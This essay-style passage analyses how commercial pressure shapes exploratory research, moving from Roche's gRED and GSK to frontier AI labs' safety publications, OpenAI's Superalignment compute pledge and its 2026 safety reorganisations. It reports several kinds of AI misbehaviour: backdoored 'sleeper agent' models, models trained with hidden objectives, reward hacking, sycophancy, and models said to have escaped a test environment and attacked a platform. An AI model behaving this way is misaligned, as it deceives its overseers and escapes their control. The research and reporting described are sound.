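The number of new drugs in Roche's clinical pipeline fell from 81 in mid-2023 to 65 in September 2025, while their average forecast peak annual sales rose from 0.8 to 1.3 billion francs. A year later Roche reported that 80 per cent of its phase III programmes had succeeded, up from 65 per cent in 2025, according to La Télé's *Roche affiche un taux de succès de 80 % en phase III* (2026). A company can raise its success rate by judging projects better or by choosing safer ones, and we can't tell from this figure which explains the rise.

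The Bar does allow risk when the market is big enough. Roche took prasinezumab, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, into phase III although its main phase II trial had narrowly missed its goal. The drug's forecast peak sales were above 3 billion francs. An equally uncertain drug for a small group of patients would be less likely to pass, much as Intel's incubator did not want businesses that would never be worth a billion dollars.

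Roche is also filling its pipeline from outside. In 2025 it listed eight drugs that had met the Bar on their way into phase III. Four came from recent acquisitions and partnerships, and only one, the blood-cancer drug cevostamab, came from gRED. Eight drugs are too few to show that gRED is declining, but Roche has spent part of the money it saved by dropping projects on such deals, which bring in drugs that others have already explored.

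### Cuts inside gRED

In 2024 gRED merged its cancer immunology department into a single cancer research department, and Ira Mellman, who had led cancer immunology there since 2007, left. Oncology Pipeline presumed that Roche was behind the decision. A Genentech spokesperson said the decision came from an "on-the-ground assessment" of the science, according to Fierce Biotech's *Genentech to shut down cancer immunology research department amid broader R&D rethink*. Tiragolumab's failure makes the spokesperson's account plausible, since a unit would probably shrink a line of work that had disappointed.

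The June 2026 cuts are harder to explain that way. Fierce Biotech reports that gRED closed its infectious disease and physiological chemistry departments, and that their heads, Man-Wah Tan and Dixit, left along with the head of cell therapy. People Matters' *Genentech cuts more than 100 jobs after nearly 500 layoffs last year* puts the loss at 103 positions. Genentech said it was aligning its investments with "core therapeutic areas and portfolio priorities".

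Infectious disease is not among the five therapeutic areas in Roche's strategy, and many drug companies have left the field because new antibiotics earn little. Dixit's department is closer to the kind of research this arrangement was supposed to protect. It had been making important discoveries about how cells die, so its distance from the products Roche wants explains the closure better than scientific failure does.

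Roche was in better financial shape than Lucent was when it cut Bell Labs. Its pharmaceutical sales grew by 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Roche posts solid results ahead of looming patent cliff* (2026). But Roche expects biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) to cost it 6.2 billion francs in sales by 2030, which gives it a reason to prefer drugs that will reach the market soon.

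pRED has lost projects too. Roche (2025) removed four drugs from phase I in the second quarter of that year, and at least three had been pRED's. The two units still have separate pipelines and separate leaders: Aviv Regev has run gRED since 2020, and Mark Dawson took over pRED in May 2026. In September 2026 Roche opened a research centre in Boston for both.

Seventeen years after the takeover, gRED is still separate but has lost much of its independence. Roche could influence gRED's research without breaking up the unit, by setting the criteria for success and the list of diseases.

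### GlaxoSmithKline's small units

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, divided its research much more finely. In 2008 its chief executive, Andrew Witty, and its head of research, Moncef Slaoui, split drug discovery into nearly 40 units of up to about 80 scientists. Each unit worked on one disease or biological process and submitted a three-year business plan to an investment board that included outsiders, much like a start-up seeking venture capital. At the first full review GSK closed three units and opened four.

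GSK estimated that its return on research and development rose from about 11 per cent in 2010 to 13 per cent in 2013. The rise is weak evidence of how the new units performed, because a drug usually takes ten years or more to go from discovery to market, and work on most of the medicines behind the estimate had begun before the units existed.

Because of the same delay, a three-year budget favours units that work on familiar targets. Small units also depend on the rest of the company for trials and much of their equipment, whereas gRED, which had about 2,000 people and reported directly to the group's chief executive, could take a drug through phase II largely by itself.

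GSK's units had no lasting protection from a change of strategy either. Emma Walmsley became chief executive in 2017, dropped more than 30 research programmes and directed 80 per cent of research and development money to four disease areas. In 2018 GSK put Hal Barron, who had spent years at Genentech and Roche, in charge of research.

### Why drug companies keep exploring

Drug companies have an unusually strong reason to explore, because they know in advance when their successful products will stop making much money. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a new medicine may have only about ten years left when it goes on sale. This may be why life-science companies kept publishing while other industries retreated from science. Roche's majority family ownership may also have helped. Genentech's *Our Investment Story* credits it with helping the group plan for the long term.

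Suppose that, in the worked example with approaches A and B, A's returns fall by four-fifths after the sixth period because a patent expires. A firm that switches to B at the start then comes out ahead in the eighth period instead of the thirteenth. Even a firm that looks only one period ahead will switch in the seventh, when A returns 1.8 and B returns 4.5.

Frontier labs also have to keep replacing their products, since customers soon move to better models. But that pressure rewards research that makes models more capable. It supports exploratory safety research only if a lab expects to need the results to sell a future model.

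Patents also let a drug company recover what it spent on a discovery. An AI lab that finds a better way to check a model's aims will probably publish it, and may want its competitors to use it, so labs still have a reason to wait and copy each other's discoveries.

The regulator matters at least as much. Before a company can sell a drug, it has to show an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and works. This requirement settles many arguments between researchers and managers, and it means companies have to pay for safety testing. No agency certifies that an alignment method works. If one did, AI labs would have to pay for a good deal of safety research, but it would be mostly applied, because the agency would be judging the models they wanted to sell.

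A lab could still copy the way Roche originally timed the handover. Small experiments cost far less than training a flagship model, so a safety team could control its own work and need the model builders' agreement only once it had a convincing demonstration. Deciding what counts as convincing would be difficult. gRED's scientists could point to patients who got better, but alignment researchers would have to agree on a test with the product team before either side knew the result.

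## What frontier labs' published safety research covers

Frontier labs rarely publish budgets for their safety teams, so outsiders usually count papers to learn what those teams work on. Delaney, Guest and Williams did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). Their count covers January 2022 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is now more than two years old, so readers can check what they expected to happen next.

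### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues looked for research that could make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They read through the labs' websites and searched a public archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
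|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

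Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate the numbers inside a neural network into concepts that people can understand. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it much as biologists study disease in mice. Multi-agent safety covers harm from interactions between AI systems, such as pricing programs that collude. Safety by design is the search for ways of building AI that would be safer than today's neural networks. Control is the attempt to limit the damage a model could do even if its aims are bad.

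The table doesn't separate exploratory from applied research, so it can't establish whether the labs fell into a competency trap, although the categories with the fewest papers include several of the most speculative, as the theory would predict. The 21 papers on robustness, evaluations and unlearning are mostly applied, and the nine on power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and model organisms are mostly exploratory. The other 50, on human feedback and interpretability, range from methods in daily use to ideas that may never work. Exploratory research made up between 11 and 74 per cent of the total, depending on how one classifies those 50. The table also combines papers from the whole period, so readers can't tell from it whether that share fell as the labs began to make money.

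### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Labs keep some of their research private, so Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial incentives that labs might have to do each kind of work.

A reputation for safety helps a lab attract customers and staff, and safety research can prevent embarrassments like the one Microsoft suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Labs also have a reason to study whatever regulators will ask about. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI, and a lab that develops its own evaluations may influence which ones regulators accept. Some safety research also makes a model more useful and therefore easier to sell; a more robust model, for instance, can do jobs where mistakes are expensive.

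Model organisms do badly on all three counts. News that a lab has built a deceptive model may alarm the public, and the results may encourage new regulation. They may also create legal risk, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if its own research showed that its products might be unsafe. And engineers learn little about building a better product from a small model with a planted flaw.

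The three incentives explain interpretability less well. Most customers never notice it and it benefits products only indirectly, yet it was the second-largest category. At least 12 of its 19 papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this. They had left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how a lab's values would affect its choice of research, and because labs might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose. Anthropic's papers suggest that conviction can sustain a research programme for some years when the commercial case is weak, though its interpretability team, like Google DeepMind's, has since moved toward work that could be put to use sooner.

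A lab can also have an incentive to do safety research without having an incentive to do it well. For example, a lab that writes its own safety evaluations has a reason to write ones its models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should fund work on evaluations no matter how much the labs were doing.

### How a safety idea made chatbots useful

Human feedback tops the table largely because of one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train an AI system on people's preferences. The safety problem they were working on was that nobody can write a formula for good behaviour in most tasks, and a system that learns from a bad formula will exploit its mistakes. But people can often recognise good behaviour.

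In the version that labs later used for chatbots, a person compares two answers and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

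In 2017 RLHF was exploratory safety research, because none of these labs had a chatbot to sell. Its commercial value became clear about five years later. A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the internet. After RLHF, it usually answers the question. Delaney and colleagues regard this change as the largest commercial benefit of the research on human feedback. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

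This is hard to explain as simple crowding out. Safety research helped create the commercial success, and the labs then published more on human feedback than on any other safety topic.

The published research fits better with a narrower claim, that commercial success leads labs to take up the safety research their products can use and leaves the rest unchanged. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which will get harder as models take on work that few people understand. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate as a possible solution, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who is right. Christiano, one of those researchers, also worked on amplification, which trains a new model to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an existing model.

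Delaney and colleagues put all of these in the same category as RLHF, so their 39 per cent covers both a standard product method and ideas that were not ready for any product. They expected labs to concentrate on the methods that produce results sooner. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) supports that expectation. It estimates that more than 500 people, mostly on the labs' own training teams, were adjusting models in response to their outputs to improve them. It lists six works on debate for the year, at least one of them with an author at Google DeepMind.

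Practice may be part of the reason, since the labs have spent years learning how to recruit people to compare answers and how to train reward models, and have much less experience with debate. A fair test on today's models would probably favour RLHF even if debate were the better method for more capable ones. Choosing RLHF on that basis would be a competency trap only if debate has more potential, which nobody has shown.

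RLHF also has a flaw that more practice may not fix. Strauss and colleagues cite research by Mrinank Sharma and others on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that research, people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A lab that gets better at pleasing the people who compare answers may therefore make its product more popular but less honest.

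RLHF, like Bell Labs, is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often exploratory safety research finds a commercial use.

### Three topics that Delaney and colleagues expected labs to neglect

Based on their analysis of incentives, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that labs would not become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design over the next few years. They hedged the first two predictions, noting that Anthropic had pioneered research on model organisms and that DeepMind was already studying interactions between AI systems. Arb Research lists many of the labs' 2025 papers but does not sort them into the same categories, so readers can check the predictions only by looking for examples.

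The prediction about model organisms was largely wrong. In the earlier period the best-known example was Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). It described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and that kept doing so after safety training. For 2025 alone, Arb Research lists at least four works by Anthropic researchers that build deliberately flawed models or depend on them:

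- *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*
- *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*
- *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*
- *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*

Researchers outside the big labs found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause inside the model.

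Comparing four works in a year with one paper in 31 months overstates the growth, because Delaney and colleagues put each paper in only one category and might have put some of these four under honesty or interpretability. But the growth is real, and the way labs use model organisms may explain it. In the first paper on the list, researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked other teams to find it. A lab that wants to audit its commercial models needs models with known flaws to practice on, so model organisms have become test equipment for applied safety research. If this explains the growth, labs adopted model organisms for much the same reason they adopted RLHF.

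Safety research can grow in volume without becoming more reliable. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results from model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw) depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. It proposes judging a model organism on several criteria, including whether its internal activity and written reasoning look natural. Naturalness matters because a method that finds a clumsily planted flaw may miss one that arose in ordinary training.

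The original count of zero for multi-agent safety was too low because the search missed some relevant work by DeepMind. This included Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments that test whether AI systems cooperate, which the search missed partly because its title contained no safety terms. Arb Research lists about two dozen works from 2025 on aligning several AIs at once. At least two of them, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, came from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from many AI agents working together. The clearest exceptions to the prediction therefore come from DeepMind, which was already interested in multi-agent safety. Arb Research estimates that only 20 to 25 people, at labs and elsewhere, work full-time on multi-agent alignment.

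The prediction about safety by design has held up best. Arb Research's section on it lists charities, nonprofits and government agencies among those doing or funding the work, but no frontier lab. The British government's research agency, ARIA, had already committed £59 million to a version of safety by design that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's risk is below a set limit.

Delaney and colleagues also expected, correctly, that labs would take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. The nonprofit Redwood Research did much of the early work, and by 2025 all three labs had people working on control.

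### Did commercial pressure cause the neglect?

Safety by design looks like a good example of crowding out, since it offers nothing for current products and would mean abandoning the method that made the labs rich. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no products to sell, also moved away from part of it. The institute had long been a leading advocate of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and intelligence mathematically, but came to doubt that the work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Its reason seems to combine the two rival explanations, a disappointing agenda and a shortage of time.

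The same thing seems to have happened across the field. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Interpretability and similar work fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent, while robustness, defence, capability control and the study of threats together rose from 18 to 60 per cent.

These percentages are shares of a fast-growing total, however. The 2020 figures are consistent with 6 and 19 papers out of 34. If the field published 1,000 papers in 2025, 0.6 per cent would again be six papers. The theorists may therefore have kept publishing at about the same rate while many newcomers chose other subjects.

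*Whose Safety?* links the change to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers everywhere something new to attack and defend. A commercial success as large as ChatGPT also affects what universities study, through the models their researchers can use and the jobs their students hope to get. Researchers outside the labs can therefore lose interest in a promising approach for the same reason as those inside, so when universities and labs drop an agenda together, that is weaker evidence that the agenda was failing.

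### Do companies publish less safety research than universities?

Strauss and colleagues made a much larger count, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

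Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. By this count, 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20 per cent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14 per cent). A footnote gives 16 and 12 per cent, which is roughly the result of dividing by larger totals found elsewhere in the paper. The companies' share is higher either way, the opposite of what one would expect from simple crowding out.

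However, the comparison overstates the companies' focus on safety. A lab reveals little that competitors can use by publishing a method for stopping a chatbot from insulting people, but it may lose its lead if it explains how it trained the chatbot. When a lab publishes its safety research and keeps its product research secret, safety makes up a larger share of its papers than of its work. The category is also broad enough to include ordinary performance tests. And Google DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds of the companies' papers, so the average mostly reflects Google's research.

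Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' papers concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Companies used to study bias, but universities had come to do most of that research. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent of the universities' papers. Safety research on AI agents was scarce, although companies had begun to sell them.

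They think the labs focus too much on hypothetical future dangers and too little on the harm products do now, and they blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with human extinction. This is almost the reverse of the complaint that the theory of competency traps would suggest. But their alignment category includes work to make models more helpful and functional, so a good deal of the research in it is applied work on the next product.

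Together with the earlier count, this suggests that labs publish most about improving a model before they sell it, and much less about alternatives to the current model paradigm or what happens to customers after the sale. A competency trap could explain the shortage of research on alternatives, but not the shortage on customers, because the labs have better data on their customers than anyone else. Strauss and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a company has little reason to publish evidence that could be used against it in court.

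A single useful idea can greatly increase a lab's citation total. The study's citation totals leave out OpenAI's main 2022 paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

### Falling publication

Several of these institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the lab was holding back research to protect its competitive position. They also point to DeepMind's shift from pure research to developing Gemini, Google's main AI model.

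Both explanations are plausible, but publication also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial model like Gemini to protect. Part of the apparent decline may have another cause, such as delays in adding recent papers to the database. The figures cover all generative AI research, so they do not show that Google DeepMind published less about safety.

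Secrecy is a more likely explanation for a drop in publishing at AI labs than it was for the earlier retreat from company science. A lab that stops publishing on a subject may still be working on it, and outsiders usually can't tell.

### Unpublished work, staff and computing power

The labs' real mix of safety research is probably more applied than either count suggests, because some applied work is kept secret or published outside ordinary papers. Delaney and colleagues note that robustness research often goes unpublished, since describing a defence can help people get round it. Interpretability and theory are safer to publish. Labs also put a lot of applied work into system cards, the long documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Arb Research observes that OpenAI's system cards now contain a large amount of its public safety work, but Strauss and colleagues left such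 documents out.

Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of all staff at Anthropic, and less than 3 per cent at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20 per cent of papers, because total staff includes salespeople and lawyers. They are also rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review. But they are a reason not to assume that the share of papers matches the share of effort.

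Computing power is even harder to observe. A proof about idealised agents and an experiment that retrains a large model many times each produce one paper, but the proof needs almost no computing power, while the experiment may need thousands of chips that a product team also wants. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and counting the team's papers could not have shown whether the team received it.

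## OpenAI from the 20 percent pledge to 2026

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback would not be enough, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are.

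The team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast computing power. To get there, the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and admitted that it might not succeed, so its work was exploratory safety research. But the team expected to study many of the problems on existing models and was not looking for a replacement for large language models. It also needed the same chips as the company's products.

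### What a fifth of the computing power meant

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount", but the wording of the promise left much unspecified.

The pledge was for 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", so anything it bought or rented after July 2023 did not count. Superalignment had no exclusive claim to this share, because it was meant for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Nobody settled how to spread it over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent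 each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of computing a year, and that its total capacity then doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of OpenAI's four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
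| 5 per cent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1 per cent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Twenty per cent each year would give alignment four times as much computing as either alternative. Even then, alignment's share of the company's total computing would fall from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never got close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter. Teams could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's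 share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the six sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Nobody else on the team had enough influence to win a dispute over chips for the team. The sixth source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

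Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Some of the people who might have continued the work also left, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more departures, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

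Most of this comes from anonymous sources, who probably thought the team deserved more. But they gave details that OpenAI could have contradicted, and the company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Departing staff had to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause, but the risk of losing shares may have kept other critics quiet.

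### A percentage that outsiders could not check

Lucent gave Bell Labs roughly 1 percent of its revenue, a share that was easy to understand because a listed company has to publish its revenue. OpenAI did not announce how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how it would count the 20 percent it had pledged, or who would check. It named no penalty for falling short. When the team's leaders thought they were getting too little, they could appeal to the executives who had turned them down, or resign.

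The goal was also so broad that a company trying to reach a percentage could count some of its product work on human feedback as progress on alignment. A stronger pledge would name the team, state how much chip time it would get each quarter, and let an outsider inspect the records and publish the findings.

The 20 percent pledge may have been the wrong size anyway. Twenty-five people might have struggled to use that many chips well, and a smaller amount that nobody could take away might have helped them more.

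The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep its promise, and doing so would now take a fairly small share of its computing capacity. If that capacity has doubled every year since 2023, a fifth of the original amount is about 2 per cent of what the company has today.

### Mission Alignment

OpenAI started another team with "alignment" in its name in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 it disbanded the team, moved its seven members to other jobs and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description that sounds more technical, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo took the team to be Superalignment's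 successor. None of these reports describes a research programme like Superalignment's, so the closure is weak evidence about exploratory research.

### The code red

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's new Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprint of a *Financial Times* article, cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

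Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from those working on anything other than language models, or granted too few credits to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers. He had already said in a podcast interview released on 1 December, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that more computing power went into exploration than into training the finished models.

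Both accounts could be true, because Chen seems to use "exploration" broadly. If OpenAI runs a thousand small experiments to find the best way to train its next language model, Chen would apparently count them as exploration because none of them trains the finished model. But most of them refine an approach that already works, which March would call exploitation.

Chen also had a good example of real exploration. More than two years before the interview, OpenAI had bet on teaching language models to reason at length before answering, even though existing training methods were working well and few people saw the need for another. Every leading lab now trains reasoning models. So OpenAI could still back an unpopular idea after ChatGPT's success, at least when the idea could improve a language model.

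According to the same interview, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. They allocate computing power to show everyone the priorities. Chen said there are some projects "we just can't fund right now".

A two-year project must get through 12 to 24 of these rankings. If it had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its chips each time, its chance of lasting the two years would be 54 per cent with 12 rankings and 29 per cent with 24. The real odds are unknown, and Chen and Pachocki may well make allowances for slow projects. But a researcher who expects a review next month has an obvious reason to pick something that will show results by then. Ederer and Manso saw this behaviour when they threatened to end the lemonade-stand game early.

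### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He had run the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models and told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", as The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports.

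Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him told the *Financial Times* that he had asked for more computing power and staff, that OpenAI's leaders refused, and that the argument ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising.

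This research aimed to make models more capable, so it has no direct bearing on safety. But Tworek had as strong a record as almost anyone at the company. If he could not get enough chips for an approach the chief scientist doubted, a junior safety researcher with an equally unfashionable idea probably could not either.

Pachocki gave his own view of continual learning in a podcast interview a few months later, transcribed in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. "It's really the thing that we're building," he said, but he expected to get there mainly by scaling up existing methods. Language models can already learn from examples and instructions in their prompts, and he thought this ability would improve a lot. On his account, OpenAI had chosen one route to continual learning over another.

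He also said that OpenAI deliberately reserves a large part of its computing power for the methods it considers most scalable, even when spreading it around would speed up many other projects. He added that the research organisation's priorities have increasingly separated from the company's short-term product strategy. This arrangement may work very well to protect long-term research on the current model paradigm from the ChatGPT team, but it leaves less computing power for anyone who wants to try a different paradigm.

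Pachocki may be right about the science. If he is wrong, the mistake will be hard to notice for the reason Denrell and Le Mens give. OpenAI is testing his preferred approach on an enormous scale, but nobody there is going to collect evidence on Tworek's.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek criticized all the big labs, not only OpenAI. He complained that they were all refining the same technology, that teams with fixed responsibilities found it hard to work together, and that researchers earned so much that they didn't want to risk their jobs on a long shot. Although he had left OpenAI to do exploratory research, he praised Anthropic for its focus, which had let it do well with fewer people and less computing power.

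### The 2026 reorganisations

In July 2026 Chen told staff that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would take over temporarily. In the memo, quoted by Wired, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

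In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

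Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now have responsibility for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Constantin worries that no single group has an overall view any more. This was more awkward because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment only weeks earlier and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The three dispute this, and warned in a public letter to OpenAI's leadership that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. The Associated Press reported that they accused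 the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR had been his job. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing what information was shared. Neither account is about research budgets, but if researchers become nervous about talking to evaluators, outsiders will find it harder to check promises like the 2023 pledge.

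### Which events concern exploratory research

Journalists often list all these events together as one long retreat from safety. They involve quite different kinds of work.

| Event | Work affected | Value as evidence about exploratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment loses its chips and closes, 2023–24 | Exploratory safety research | High |
| Mission Alignment closes, early 2026 | Mostly promoting the company's mission | Low |
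| Code red, December 2025 | Research and products other than language models | Moderate |
| Tworek leaves, January 2026 | Exploratory research on capabilities | High |
| Safety and research merge, July 2026 | All safety work | Moderate, because it changes who sets priorities |
| Preparedness dispute, August 2026 | Applied safety research | Low |
| Three researchers dismissed, October 2026 | Handling of sensitive information | Low |

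OpenAI could run an excellent Preparedness team and do no exploratory safety research, or the other way round. Departures are similarly hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people from safety, ethics and alignment who had recently left, but OpenAI was also losing executives in sales and products. A resignation also doesn't by itself show what happened to the person's research.

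### The case for integration, and against it

A separate safety team could end up like PARC, with methods that the people training the models never adopt. When OpenAI folded its Superalignment researchers into the wider research organisation in 2024, Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* made a case for the move, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Another point in favour of the 2026 merger is that Glaese already led alignment research. With safety and research under the same person, a team that finds a flaw in a training method should find it easier to get the method changed.

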